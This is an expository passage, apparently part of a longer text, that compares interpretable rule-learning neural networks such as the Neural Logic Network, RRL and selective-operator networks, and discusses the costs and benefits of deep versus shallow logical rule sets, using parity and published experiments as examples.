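A two-layer network can still be hard to read, because two layers can hold thousands of rules. The Neural Logic Network of Perreault and colleagues therefore also restricts what its units can do, and its training procedure is designed to keep the rules few and short.

### Negation in one layer only

The core of the network is a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF). Each hidden unit is an AND of features or their negations, and each output unit is an OR of hidden units. Output units cannot negate hidden units, so their weights run from 0 to 1 instead of from −1 to 1.

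This asymmetry rules out the rewriting that De Morgan's laws normally allow. We can't replace "green AND ball" with its opposite, because the output unit would then have to negate it, which it can't do. Every hidden unit therefore stays an AND.

The asymmetry also means that a hidden unit can turn an output on but not off. When a rule is satisfied, the output is on regardless of what the other hidden units do, so we can read each hidden unit as a rule in its own right.

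The network can still represent any logical formula, because every formula can be written in disjunctive normal form (DNF). If the output should be on for everything except green balls, the rules "not green" and "not a ball" are enough. With only two classes, the network needs one output unit, and anything the rules don't cover belongs to the other class.

### Small layers inside each rule

Most tables contain categories and numbers as well as yes-or-no features. The network converts these with small layers of its own.

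In tic-tac-toe, each square holds an X, an O or nothing. A rule has an OR unit for each square that selects the acceptable values. The unexpected rule that X has won if there is no O on a diagonal uses three of these units, each meaning "X or empty". Without them, the network would need $2^3 = 8$ separate rules, one for each way to fill three squares with Xs and blanks. Perreault and colleagues call this a limited form of predicate invention. The OR units don't need negation, since "not O" means "X or empty".

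The network uses threshold units for each numerical feature. Each unit's output rises continuously from 0 to 1 around a boundary, and training adjusts both the boundary and how sharply the output rises. AND units combine thresholds into intervals, and OR units combine intervals into collections such as "under 0.1 or between 10 and 15". By default, each numerical feature has 32 thresholds and 33 intervals.

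A numerical feature therefore passes through five layers of learned units: thresholds, intervals, collections, rules and the final OR. Three of the connections between these layers join ANDs and ORs, the arrangement that makes definitions grow rapidly. A rule that tests three numerical features and accepts two intervals for each expands into eight plain rules.

Every unit below the rule depends on a single feature, so nobody needs to write out the full expression. We can describe when a unit is active with a phrase like "under 0.1 or between 10 and 15", or mark those ranges on a number line. The network can therefore have more than two layers where the intermediate concepts are easy to state. It avoids extra depth where one hidden concept that mixes several features would feed into another.

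Each rule has its own OR units, grouped in what Perreault and colleagues call a *rule module*. The modules share only the raw category values, thresholds and intervals. Each rule needs only one OR unit per categorical feature, because a rule that required both "red or green" and "green or blue" could just require "green". Separate modules reduce the number of parameters and let the rules learn more independently. They also make the rules easier to read, because changing the acceptable colours in one rule doesn't change the meaning of any other.

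### From trained weights to rules

In the experiments, the network starts with 128 random rule modules. Training minimises the squared error of the predictions plus two penalties. The first is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, so it pushes unnecessary weights towards 0 and shortens the rules. The second applies only to units whose absolute weights add up to less than 1 and stops rules from becoming empty.

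Some rules still stop learning because their bias, or every weight from them to the outputs, has fallen to 0. After each pass through the training data, the procedure gives these dead rules new random weights but sets their weights to the outputs to 0, so a reset rule has no effect until training changes those weights. This helped very little in the ablations, raising the average score by at most about 0.25 percentage points on any data set.

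Rounding the weights to −1, 0 or 1 matters more for readability. Perreault and colleagues round them one at a time, from largest to smallest, starting with the output layer, instead of simply keeping every weight whose size is above 0.5 and dropping the rest. For a weight of −0.65, they measure the error on all the training data with the weight at −1 and again at 0, and keep the better value before moving on. They then briefly retrain the biases and thresholds, which can stay fractional without making the rules hard to read.

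This careful rounding didn't reduce accuracy on average. Over five data sets, the mean F1 score was 94.9% with it, 94.1% with the simple cut-off and 94.6% without any rounding. The F1 score combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases that the model finds. These differences are smaller than the typical variation between random starting points. The method is slow because it makes new passes through the data for every weight, and the network for a data set of 400 kidney patients starts with 68,513 parameters.

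The procedure then prunes the network by removing each remaining weight in turn and restoring it only if the error has increased, repeating this until nothing changes. Finally, it sets each rule's bias to the proportion of the cases the rule covers that belong to its class. It deletes any rule that covers only cases covered by a more reliable rule for the same class.

Pruning can leave more rules than necessary when there are numerical features. Close to a threshold, a rule may have a value of only 0.8. A second, nearly equivalent rule raises the output to $1 - 0.2^2 = 0.96$, which reduces the error without changing the decision. For the kidney patients, Perreault and colleagues merged five trained networks and pruned the result to 11 rules, but four of those rules were enough to classify every patient correctly.

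### Why deeper networks are harder to train

Perreault and colleagues stopped at two layers to keep the network readable and to avoid the *vanishing gradient* problem, in which the signal used to update each weight becomes extremely weak.

The cause is multiplication. Gradient descent adjusts a weight according to how much a small change in it would affect the error. For an AND unit $u$ with inputs $c_k$, weights $w_k$ between 0 and 1 and a bias of 1, the effect of weight $w_j$ on the unit is

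$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial w_j} = -(1-c_j)\prod_{k\neq j}\bigl(1-w_k(1-c_k)\bigr).$$

*Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learning for Interpretable Classification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses this derivative to explain why the gradient vanishes. Every factor in the product lies between 0 and 1. Suppose an AND unit has 100 yes-or-no inputs, half of them on, and random weights. The inputs that are on contribute factors of 1, but the others contribute about 50 random numbers between 0 and 1. Their product is typically around $e^{-50}$, or $2 \times 10^{-22}$, so training hardly changes the weight. The same happens in an OR unit when many of its inputs are on.

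More layers make this worse because the signal for an early weight also has to pass through every later unit. If each later layer passed on a hundredth of the signal, only a millionth would remain after three layers.

Keeping the network shallow makes training easier but doesn't fix the problem, because one layer with many inputs is enough to cause it, as the example shows. Two-layer networks have it too, and Perreault and colleagues list it among the severe limitations of their own network. They start all AND biases at 1 and all OR biases at 0 to make the first gradients as strong as possible.

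Wang and colleagues changed the formula instead. If $P$ is the product that an AND unit would normally output, their version outputs

$$\frac{1}{1-\ln P}.$$

This is still 1 when $P$ is 1 and approaches 0 as $P$ does, but much more slowly. For $P = e^{-50}$ it is 1/51, or about 0.02, and the gradient for an input that is off is at least about 0.0004, which is small but enough to learn from.

### Several logical layers and a weighted sum

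Wang and colleagues use this formula in the Rule-based Representation Learner, or RRL. Each of its logical layers contains both AND units and OR units, so two logical layers can represent both ORs of ANDs and ANDs of ORs. This can save a lot of space, since an AND of $n$ two-feature ORs has $2n$ literals as it stands and $n \cdot 2^n$ when written as a DNF. Skip connections let a layer use the units from two layers below, so the network can bypass an unnecessary layer. The last layer gives each rule a weight for each class and adds up the weights of the satisfied rules.

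The RRL also needs a special training method because its logical weights have to end up as 0 or 1. When the weights are rounded, the product in the derivative contains only zeros and ones, and a single zero makes the gradient zero. *Gradient grafting* avoids this by running a rounded and a graded version of the network together. The error comes from the rounded version's predictions, and the graded version determines how each weight should change to reduce it.

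With more layers, grafting also begins to fail. The graded and rounded versions give slightly different values in the first layer, and the difference grows with each layer until the graded version approximates the rounded one poorly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Rules for Scalable Data Representation and Classification*, fixed this by feeding the rounded outputs of each layer into the next graded layer. They trained networks with one to four logical layers on two data sets. The four-layer networks did not converge well with the original method, but with the new one, three-layer networks reached a lower training error than those with one or two layers.

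So the difficulty of training is a weaker argument against a third or fourth layer than it used to be. But the experiment compared only training error, so it doesn't show whether the deeper networks were harder to read. In the 2021 paper, Wang and colleagues report the average rule length for each of 13 data sets. It was below 13 conditions for 11 of them, and 34.5 and 38.3 for the other two, one of clothing images and one of Facebook pages. They don't separate these averages by depth, so we can't tell whether extra layers made the rules longer.

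Wang and colleagues' measure of complexity also favours deep networks. They count the network's connections instead of the total length of its rules, because several rules can share the same parts. This is a reasonable measure of the network's size, but it doesn't include the work of a reader who has no good name for a shared unit and has to reread its definition wherever it appears. Even so, they suggest using fewer logical layers as one way to simplify the network.

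### Why a weighted sum spreads meaning

The weighted sum, which Perreault and colleagues suspect causes the RRL's extra rules, also makes the rules harder to interpret. The second of the Monk's problems, a standard set of artificial tests, shows why. The task is to decide whether exactly two of six attributes have their first value. As a DNF, this takes 15 rules, one for each pair of attributes, with six conditions each.

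A weighted sum can do it with much shorter rules. Suppose six units each detect that one attribute has its first value, and 15 units each detect this for a pair of attributes. Give the single units a weight of 1.5 and the pairs a weight of −1. If $n$ attributes have their first value, the sum is

$$1.5n - \frac{n(n-1)}{2}.$$

This gives 0, 1.5, 2, 1.5 and 0 as $n$ goes from 0 to 4, and negative numbers after that. The sum exceeds 1.75 only when $n$ is 2.

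All 21 hidden units are easy to read, but none of them is a rule for the answer. Each pair unit counts against a yes answer, even though one of them is on whenever the answer is yes. The concept "exactly two" exists only in the weights and the threshold, so we have to do the arithmetic to find it.

The RRL may not have found this solution, but its results on the problem look similar. Perreault and colleagues report that it reached an F1 score of 95.3% with 101 rules of about two conditions each, none of which was one of the 15 true rules. On tic-tac-toe, its rules also averaged about two conditions, too few to describe three Xs in a line.

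A weighted sum of rules is much easier to interpret when there are few rules. In 2023, Wang and colleagues presented an RRL that predicted whether patients with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's disease, with an F1 score of 87%. It had six rules, few enough that a doctor could reasonably take them all in. One rule combined a high reading on a brain scan with a small entorhinal cortex, and had a weight of 0.80 for Alzheimer's and −0.24 against.

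For larger networks, they recommend reading the rules with large weights first. They admit that the many rules with small weights make the network more accurate but less interpretable. The advice has a limit, because a hundred small weights can together outweigh one large weight.

### Letting each unit choose AND or OR

In both of these designs, someone decides in advance which units are ANDs and which are ORs. Wei and Zhu (2024) leave this to training in *Interpretable Classification via a Rule Network with Selective Logical Operators*. Each unit in their two logical layers has an extra weight whose sign determines whether the unit is an AND or an OR. Units in the second layer can connect only to units of the other type in the first, so every second-layer unit is an OR of ANDs or an AND of ORs. The network can negate features but not hidden units. Like the RRL, it ends with a weighted sum.

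Two-layer rule networks avoid vanishing gradients by not using multiplication. Every unit has a value of −1 or 1. An AND unit takes the minimum of its inputs, and an OR unit takes the maximum. If 50 of an AND unit's 100 inputs are −1, each of those 50 receives a fiftieth of the gradient.

The freedom to choose brings back some of the ambiguity that Perreault and colleagues removed. In Wei and Zhu's loan application example, one rule is on if the credit score is below 600 and income is below $30,000, or if the debt ratio is above 0.5. It has a weight of 0.3 for approval and 0.8 for rejection. By De Morgan's laws, its opposite is on if the score is at least 600 or income is at least $30,000, and the debt ratio is at most 0.5. Negating a unit only changes the sign of its value, so we can replace the rule with its opposite, reverse the signs of its weights and get the same decision every time.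 The network could learn either version, even though one describes bad applicants and the other acceptable ones.

Because a false rule counts as −1, we also have to consider rules that aren't satisfied. For an applicant with a score of 720, an income of $65,000 and a debt ratio of 0.22, the rule above is false and contributes −0.3 to approval and −0.8 to rejection. A second rule is true and contributes 0.7 to approval and 0.2 to rejection. Approval wins by 0.4 to −0.6, and half of that lead comes from the false rule.

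Wei and Zhu tested whether their network could recover known rules from 50,000 artificial examples with three features. It found all four target formulas or exact equivalents, while the RRL found none. When negated features were added, the RRL found one of the four but also produced two wrong rules. On 13 real data sets, Wei and Zhu report that their network had the best average rank of 26 methods, 1.77 against 4.62 for the RRL. That ranking is hard to trust because each of six older methods has the same score on the tic-tac-toe data set as on a banknote data set. Wei and Zhu also list the RRL's score on a chess data set as 79.7%, where Wang and colleagues had reported 89.7%.

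### Recovering known rules

The best evidence for the Neural Logic Network comes from problems where we know the right rules. *Boolean networks* are simple models of how genes regulate each other. Each gene is on or off, and rules determine its next state from the current state of the others. For example, gene 3 might switch on if gene 4 is off, or if gene 1 is on and gene 2 is off. Perreault and colleagues took four published models with 10 to 15 genes and 23 to 54 rules, and trained the Neural Logic Network to predict the next state.

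When trained on 16% of all possible states, the network predicted between 97.7% and 100% of the held-out cases correctly, depending on the model. With 40%, it reached 100% on all four models and recovered the rules, except for redundant ones. The amount of data varies greatly with the number of genes, since 16% is about 160 states for ten genes and over 5,000 for fifteen.

It was not always the best method. NN-LFIT, which trains an ordinary neural network and then approximates it with rules, did better on both ten-gene models with 8% of the states (96.6% against 92.4%, and 98.8% against 91.6%). But NN-LFIT didn't finish within the five-hour limit on the two larger models.

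Readable rules can still differ from the true ones. In one gene model, the true rule was that gene 7 switches on gene 15. The network learned two rules instead, one for when gene 10 is also on and one for when it is off. Together they are equivalent to the true rule, but someone reading either one might think gene 10 matters. In another model, with too little data, the network replaced two four-condition rules with one three-condition rule that was too general, and a reader couldn't detect the error from the rule's form.

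On tic-tac-toe, the Neural Logic Network found exactly the eight winning lines, while the RRL found 75% of them on average, along with about 300 other rules. On the Monk's problem, the Neural Logic Network recovered 53% of the 15 rules and had an F1 score of 79.2%. The RRL recovered none of the rules but had a much higher F1 score. How well a network predicts is therefore a poor guide to whether it has found the true rules.

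### Results on ordinary tables

Perreault and colleagues also compared the network with the RRL and with *optimal decision diagrams*, flowcharts that a search procedure fits to the data. Each entry below shows the F1 score and the average number of rules.

| Data set | Neural Logic Network | RRL | Decision diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100%, 8 rules | 100%, 314 rules | 83.9%, 30 rules |
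| Chess endgame | 99.3%, 9 rules | 99.5%, 462 rules | 97.9%, 19 rules |
| Monk's problem | 79.2%, 19 rules | 95.3%, 101 rules | 66.7%, 17 rules |
| Kidney disease | 98.1%, 7 rules | 98.9%, 35 rules | 97.7%, 3 rules |
| Wine | 94.4%, 29 rules | 95.6%, 39 rules | 95.9%, 4 rules |
| Income | 65.4%, 69 rules | 80.3%, 2,855 rules | 60.5%, 6 rules |

On tic-tac-toe, the chess endgame and kidney disease, the Neural Logic Network is about as accurate as the RRL but uses only between a fiftieth and a fifth as many rules. On wine, the decision diagram beats it, using four rules to the network's 29. So the network does best when a short list of rules underlies the data, and otherwise it has no clear advantage in readability.

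The income data are the worst case. The 69 rules have an average of 22.5 conditions each, or about 1,560 in total, which is too many for most people to find readable. However, the gap in accuracy may be smaller than it looks. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, scores 70.5% in this comparison but 80.6% in the one by Wang and colleagues, who average the F1 score over both classes. The RRL scores between 80% and 81% in both comparisons. The 80.3% in the table may therefore be an average over both classes, while the other scores are for one class only.

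Counting rules also makes the Neural Logic Network look a little simpler than it is, because one of its rules can contain several ORs. Perreault and colleagues point this out for a data set of network connections, where the Neural Logic Network learned 24 rules for detecting attacks and an older method, Logical Analysis of Data, used 37. A rule that accepts any of four values for each of two categories would count as 16 rules in the older method. The Neural Logic Network had a higher F1 score on the training data (99.7% against 95.9%) but a lower one on test data that included new types of attack (81.4% against 84.8%).

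The two kinds of output layer are read differently on the kidney data. The four rules that together classify all 400 patients correctly include one with a single condition: if a patient has diabetes, they have chronic kidney disease. A merged and pruned RRL also classifies every patient correctly, with 13 rules, most with one condition. In that model, diabetes adds 0.31 to the score for kidney disease, while a creatinine level of at most 1.27 subtracts 1.00.

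Perreault and colleagues warn that perfect accuracy on such a small data set doesn't prove the rules are right, and the rule about diabetes is clearly too general. A doctor who has treated diabetic patients with healthy kidneys would notice this immediately, but would find it much harder to say whether a weight of 0.31 is wrong.

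## What is lost by staying shallow?

Some patterns can't be written as a short list of rules. The standard example is parity, which is on when an odd number of features are on. A stairwell light with a switch on every floor behaves this way.

As we saw with six features, a flat list needs a separate rule for every input that makes parity true. Half of all inputs do, so $R$ features need $2^{R-1}$ rules, or 16 for five features and 512 for ten. The network of Perreault and colleagues starts with 128 rules, which would be enough for parity on at most eight features.

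Beck and Fürnkranz (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation into Deep and Shallow Rule Learning*, point out that intermediate concepts make parity much smaller. With features $x_1$ to $x_5$, we can start from the last two and add one feature at a time:

- $p_4$ = ($x_4$ AND NOT $x_5$) OR (NOT $x_4$ AND $x_5$)
- $p_3$ = ($x_3$ AND NOT $p_4$) OR (NOT $x_3$ AND $p_4$)
- $p_2$ = ($x_2$ AND NOT $p_3$) OR (NOT $x_2$ AND $p_3$)
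- $p_1$ = ($x_1$ AND NOT $p_2$) OR (NOT $x_1$ AND $p_2$)

Here $p_4$ is on if exactly one of the last two features is on, $p_3$ is on if an odd number of the last three are on, and $p_1$ is the parity of all five. Each line holds two rules with two conditions each, so $R$ features need $2(R-1)$ rules.

| Features | Rules in the flat list | Conditions in the flat list | Rules in the chain | Conditions in the chain |
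|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 512 | 5,120 | 18 | 36 |
| 20 | 524,288 | 10,485,760 | 38 | 76 |

Two layers can still express parity or any other yes-or-no function. Beck and Fürnkranz compare this to the theorem that an ordinary neural network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if the layer is large enough. But staying shallow can make the network too large to train or read.

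### How much an extra layer saves

The chain needs few rules but many layers. Each line takes a layer of ANDs and a layer of ORs, so five features need eight layers and ten need 18. If we combine the features in pairs and then combine the results in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, ten features need eight layers, and the number of rules stays at 18.

Adding one layer to a flat list greatly reduces the number of units needed to check whether an odd number of 100 features are on. We split the features into ten groups of ten and call a group odd if an odd number of its features are on. The total is odd exactly when an odd number of groups are odd, which can happen in 512 ways. We write one AND for each way, to check that every group is odd or even as required, and put an OR on top. We can write "this group is odd" as an AND of 512 ORs, each of which excludes one even combination, and "this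 group is even" in the same way. An AND of ANDs is a larger AND, so these checks add only one layer, at the bottom. The whole network has 10,240 ORs, 512 ANDs and the final OR, or 10,753 units in three layers. A flat list would need $2^{99}$ rules, about $6 \times 10^{29}$.

In 1986, Johan Håstad proved that no design with a fixed number of layers can do much better. A network of ANDs and ORs of any fan-in, with $d$ layers and negation only at the features, needs at least

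$$2^{\,c\,n^{1/(d-1)}}$$

units to compute the parity of $n$ features, where $c$ is a positive constant that may depend on $d$ and $n$ is large enough. A bound of this form also follows from Boppana's limit on average sensitivity, which we used to compare activation patterns. Parity has an average sensitivity of $n$, so $n$ can be at most of the order of $(\log s)^{d-1}$ for a network with $s$ units, and solving for $s$ gives the formula.

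For 100 features, $n^{1/(d-1)}$ is 100 with two layers, 10 with three and about 4.6 with four. Each added layer reduces this number by less than the one before, but at any fixed depth the required network size still grows faster than any power of $n$. The bound doesn't apply to networks with XOR gates, which can compute the parity of 100 features with 99 gates.

Small size doesn't make the three-layer network readable, though. Each of its 512 ANDs has 5,120 inputs.

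### The same learner at three depths

Most real concepts are less extreme than parity. To see whether depth helps with more ordinary ones, Beck and Fürnkranz generated 20 artificial data sets. Each contained all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no features, labelled by a random AND/OR network with five hidden layers.

One of the resulting concepts takes nine rules when written flat:

(b AND NOT d AND i) OR (b AND h AND i) OR (b AND d AND f AND h) OR (NOT b AND c AND i) OR (NOT b AND i AND j) OR (c AND h) OR (c AND NOT d) OR (NOT d AND j) OR (h AND j)

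The same concept is much shorter when nested:

(((b AND i) OR c OR j) AND ((NOT b AND i) OR NOT d OR h)) OR (b AND d AND f AND h)

The flat version uses 23 ANDs and ORs, and the nested version uses 11. Eight of the nine flat rules come from multiplying out the two brackets of three alternatives each, which gives nine combinations, one of them contradictory. But a shorter formula isn't necessarily easier to learn, because a network also has to learn which connections to leave out. Beck and Fürnkranz count at least 215 yes-or-no weights that a network has to get right to find the nested version, compared with 189 for the flat one.

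Beck and Fürnkranz trained networks with one, three and five hidden layers using the same simple method, which tests the effect of switching each connection on or off, keeps the single change that most improves accuracy on a small batch of examples, and repeats. The network with one hidden layer had 20 units in that layer, and none of the artificial concepts needed more than 20 rules, so it could in principle represent all of them. For comparison, they also ran Ripper, an established program that learns flat rules, and CART, which learns decision trees. They trained each learner on half of the examples and tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves.

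| Data | One hidden layer | Three hidden layers | Five hidden layers | Ripper | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 artificial data sets (mean) | 93.9% | 95.0% | 94.7% | 95.9% | 96.4% |
| Car evaluation | 85.7% | 90.2% | 90.0% | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| Connect-4 | 76.0% | 77.1% | 77.3% | 73.3% | 82.0% |
| Chess endgame | 97.3% | 96.4% | 96.7% | 98.1% | 98.9% |
| Mushrooms | 99.3% | 97.8% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% |
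| Tic-tac-toe | 95.4% | 92.0% | 89.6% | 100% | 92.2% |
| Congressional votes | 92.6% | 92.9% | 96.6% | 88.0% | 92.9% |

On the artificial data, the better of the two deep networks beat the shallow one on 16 of the 20 sets. The difference in average rank from the shallow network was significant at the 95% level for the network with three hidden layers and at the 90% level for the one with five. But the lead was only about one percentage point, and deep networks had generated the problems. Ripper, which is as flat as the shallow network, beat both deep networks on average, so the choice of learning method mattered about as much as depth.

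The results on real data are mixed. Of the three networks, the one with five hidden layers did best on Connect-4, mushrooms and votes, the one with three on cars, and the one with a single hidden layer on tic-tac-toe and the chess endgame. Beck and Fürnkranz have a plausible explanation for some of these results. In tic-tac-toe, a pair of marks in a line can be completed in only one way, so learning the pair as a separate concept helps little. In Connect-4, a partial line can be part of several winning lines, so a deeper network can reuse it. The chess data already contain the useful intermediate concepts, because a researcher designed the features by hand so that a decision tree could learn the endgame.

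### Why parity was missing from the test

The training method could hardly have learned parity, which would have been the obvious test. Suppose the network has found $p_2$, the parity of the last four features. Without $x_1$, $p_2$ doesn't help predict the answer, because the total is odd for exactly half of the inputs where $p_2$ is on and half of those where it is off. A method that keeps only changes that improve accuracy would therefore not keep $p_2$. So Beck and Fürnkranz generated concepts that a network could learn step by step, with each layer bringing it closer to the answer.

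So parity, the function that gains most from depth, is also one where a greedy learner can't detect the gain until it has finished. One way around this is to make each intermediate concept a separate task. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) describes a text-editing system that first learns programs for the easier problems in a set, then reuses them for harder ones, building a hierarchy of programs. For parity, this would mean learning it for two features before three. Someone has to supply the smaller problems, or at least a set that includes them.

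### Better flat learners and smaller deep formulas

A better search has since removed most of the shallow network's errors. Pammer, Fürnkranz and Sinnl (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, trained flat networks on the same 20 artificial data sets, again with 20 hidden units. They described the whole network as a set of linear constraints and used a solver to look for the weights that best balanced few errors against few conditions, rather than changing one connection at a time. Mean accuracy was 99.6% with a limit of six minutes per run.

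This result suggests that flatness wasn't why the shallow network reached only 93.9%. The comparison with the 2021 results is inexact, though, because Pammer and colleagues trained on 90% of the examples each time instead of 50%. Their method also reached 100% on tic-tac-toe and on the second Monk's problem, where the Neural Logic Network had recovered only about half of the rules.

The drawback is that the solver is slow. On a census data set with over 48,000 people, it reached only 80.3% accuracy after two hours when it started from scratch. Starting from Ripper's rules and removing 70% of the connections that Ripper hadn't used raised accuracy to 85.5%. Pammer and colleagues leave deeper networks to future work, so we don't know whether the same kind of search would give depth a larger advantage.

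In *On the Potential of Deep Symbolic Models for Classification Problems*, Beck, Fürnkranz and Huynh (2025) used logic minimisation instead of a learning method for part of their comparison of flat and deep models. Logic minimisation searches for the shortest formula for a function, and they used it to produce minimal flat and deep formulas for artificial problems. They varied the number of features and training examples, and found that the deep formulas were noticeably less complex in some cases. They also compared the accuracy of flat and deep models with the same maximum complexity, and took their results overall as encouragement to develop learners for deep rule sets of limited size.

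One argument for depth is that deep formulas can express more within a given length. For example, if we use each of four features exactly once, without negation, we can write 15 different flat formulas but 52 nested ones. With five features, we can write 52 flat formulas and 472 nested ones. The nested formulas include all the flat ones, so the best nested formula of a given length fits the training data at least as well as the best flat one. It may not predict new cases better, because a larger choice also gives a learner more ways to fit the training data by accident.

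### What the deep networks learned

We can't tell from an improvement in accuracy whether the hidden units are readable. In the journal version of *An Empirical Investigation Into Deep and Shallow Rule Learning*, Beck and Fürnkranz examined networks trained on one of the artificial data sets and two of the Monk's problems.

On the artificial data set, the network with three hidden layers turned out to be effectively shallow. After it was simplified by hand, its last two layers did nothing, and the rest was much like the flat network. The extra layers may have helped training by offering several routes to a correct answer, but they also hid the fact that the finished model was a list of rules.

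The network with five hidden layers did use its depth, but clumsily. One early unit detected "h and not e". Later units combined it with other concepts by AND and then by OR, which produced "h and not e" again. Beck and Fürnkranz found the structure hard to interpret even after removing redundant parts. On the third Monk's problem, which contains deliberate errors in the labels, they thought the deepest network had generalised better because it was easier to prune. They noted that this gain came with a loss of interpretability.

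These networks came from a crude training method with no penalty for unnecessary connections, so they are probably messier than necessary. But tidying up afterwards doesn't always help. In *Structuring Rule Sets Using Binary Decision Diagrams*, Beck, Fürnkranz and Huynh (2021) looked for intermediate concepts in flat rules by turning the rules into a decision diagram that merges identical branches, then turning the diagram back into rules with new concepts.

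Merging equivalent branches can make a decision tree smaller. A tree that checks whether an odd or even number of five features are true contains 31 questions. The merged diagram has nine, because after each feature we only need to remember whether the count so far is odd or even. On small artificial data sets, the method reliably found intermediate concepts and made the rules more compact, but on a simple real data set, the structures it found were too complex to interpret.

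### Does structure help the reader?

A well-organised deep formula may be easier to understand than a long list of rules. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019) argue for this in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, using parity as an example. They consider a chain of rules for parity much easier to comprehend than a flat list because the chain has far fewer rules and builds the concept gradually from smaller concepts.

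They also admit that they know of no psychological work that supports this. The closest evidence they cite is an experiment on family relations by Schmid and colleagues, in which an invented concept for "parent" brought no general benefit. Fürnkranz and colleagues expected intermediate concepts to help only if readers found them meaningful, and were surprised that meaningful names did not consistently make people faster.

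Their own experiments give another reason to be cautious about favouring short rules. They asked 390 people to compare pairs of rules on subjects such as films and mushrooms and choose the more plausible one, collecting nearly 3,000 judgements. People showed no general preference for shorter rules, and in two of the four subjects they preferred longer ones. However, the experiments tested only whether people found a rule convincing, not whether they could use it.

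Fürnkranz and colleagues define one model as more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases. By that definition, the chain is probably more comprehensible for ten features, even to a reader who doesn't notice the pattern. It takes nine steps, each comparing two values. With the flat list, the reader has to find the one matching rule among 512, or check all of them if none matches. With five features the choice is less clear, because 16 rules fit on half a page and people in the experiments with aliens were faster when concepts were written out.

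A reader who follows the four lines for five features could get every answer right without realising that the network detects whether an odd number of features are true. That reader knows $p_3$ only as "$x_3$ or $p_4$ but not both". Unfolding this definition to find out more leads back towards the flat list, because the number of rules doubles at each step, from two for $p_4$ to 16 for $p_1$.

A reader who recognises parity can replace all of this with "an odd number of features are on". The same phrase describes every unit in the chain, each for a different set of features. But that reader no longer needs the chain, and could also have recognised parity from the flat list, where every rule mentions all five features and requires one, three or five of them to be on.

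Recognising the general pattern isn't quite enough, either. The chain in Beck and Fürnkranz's *Beyond DNF* is almost identical to ours, but its two bottom rules are "$x_4$ and $x_5$ are both on" and "$x_4$ and $x_5$ are both off". Its top concept is therefore on when an even number of features are on. The other six rules have exactly the same form in both versions, so someone who reads only the top three lines can't tell whether the network detects odd or even counts, whereas any single rule in the flat list would be enough to tell.

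A small change to the chain shows how much its readability depends on the pattern. Suppose we replace the third-from-top line with $p_3$ = $x_3$ AND $p_4$ and leave the others alone. The chain shrinks from eight rules to seven and the flat list from 16 to ten, but "an odd number of features" no longer describes the output, and no equally simple phrase does. A reader who glanced at the other three lines and assumed that this was still parity would be wrong on 24 of the 32 inputs.

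Other nested formulas don't depend on recognising a pattern. Seidl, in *Reason with SAT for Rule Learning*, gives the example

(a OR b) AND (c OR d) AND (e OR (f AND g)).

The nested version uses each of its seven features once, while the flat version needs eight rules with 28 conditions in total. The nested version is like a set menu, which lists the choices for each course instead of every possible meal. Each bracket has its own features, so a reader can check it separately. In the parity chain, by contrast, every line depends on the one before it, so the reader has to know what that line means or work it out again.

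## Can a deep network be explained without reading its hidden layers?

A reader of the parity chain could ignore what $p_3$ means and ask only which inputs switch the output on. We can do this with a network of any depth by running it on many inputs and recording its outputs. *Logic Explained Networks* (Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) builds a family of methods on this idea. The networks can have ordinary hidden layers of weighted sums, and only the inputs have to be readable. Each input is a named concept with a value between 0 and 1. For images, a separate network first detects the concepts, and the explanation depends on the unchecked assumption that they match their labels.

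### From a network to a truth table

Suppose a network with some number of hidden layers sorts toys by three concepts: green, ball and heavy. After training, we run it on all the toys in the data and round its inputs and output at 0.5. A toy with values of 0.9 for green, 0.8 for ball and 0.3 for heavy, and an output of 0.1, becomes "green, a ball, not heavy: off". We then list each combination that occurs:

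| Green | Ball | Heavy | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | on |
| yes | yes | no | off |
| yes | no | no | off |
| no | yes | yes | on |
| no | yes | no | on |
| no | no | no | off |

Each row with the answer "on" gives an AND of three literals, and joining the three ANDs with OR gives a DNF. It simplifies to

(ball AND heavy) OR (ball AND NOT green).

We would do the same for two hidden layers or fifty. The formula may still be very long. For example, the parity of ten features needs 512 rules however we obtain them.

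This formula agrees with the network on every toy in the data. But the table has six rows instead of eight, because every heavy toy was a ball. Suppose the network has learned the function $r$ from earlier, which checks green toys for weight and all others for shape. It would then accept a heavy green stick, which the formula rejects. We could instead fill in the missing rows with whichever answers make the formula shortest, which gives "heavy OR (ball AND NOT green)". That formula accepts the heavy green stick, but it also accepts a heavy blue stick, which the network rejects. We can't tell from the data which version is right. Ciravegna and colleagues explicitly assume that their formulas also hold for combinations outside the data.

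### Keeping only a few concepts

The number of possible rows doubles with each concept. One of the data sets in these experiments describes hospital patients by 90 features, which allows about $10^{27}$ combinations, so a readable formula has to leave out most of the features.

Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks*, made this selection part of training. For each class, they add up the absolute weights that lead from concept $j$ into the first hidden layer. If this total is $\gamma_j$ and the largest total is $\gamma_{\max}$, the concept's score is

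$$\tilde\alpha_j = e^{(\gamma_j-\gamma_{\max})/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the concepts compete. The network multiplies each input by its score before using it. With $\tau = 0.7$, the value for the hospital data, concepts with total weights of 3.0, 2.8 and 1.0 get scores of 1, 0.75 and 0.06. The truth table includes only concepts with a score of at least 0.5, so here it would keep two.

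Training also penalises the *entropy* of the scores after rescaling them to add up to 1. The entropy is zero when one concept has the entire score and highest when all concepts score equally, so the penalty pushes the network to rely on few concepts. In a small test by Barbiero and colleagues, the entropy penalty removed the irrelevant features, while the more usual penalty on the sum of absolute weights left one with a score of about 0.99.

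The formula also leaves out rare cases. Barbiero and colleagues rank the ANDs by how many examples they cover and add them one at a time, as long as this improves the formula's accuracy on held-out data.

### How well the formulas match

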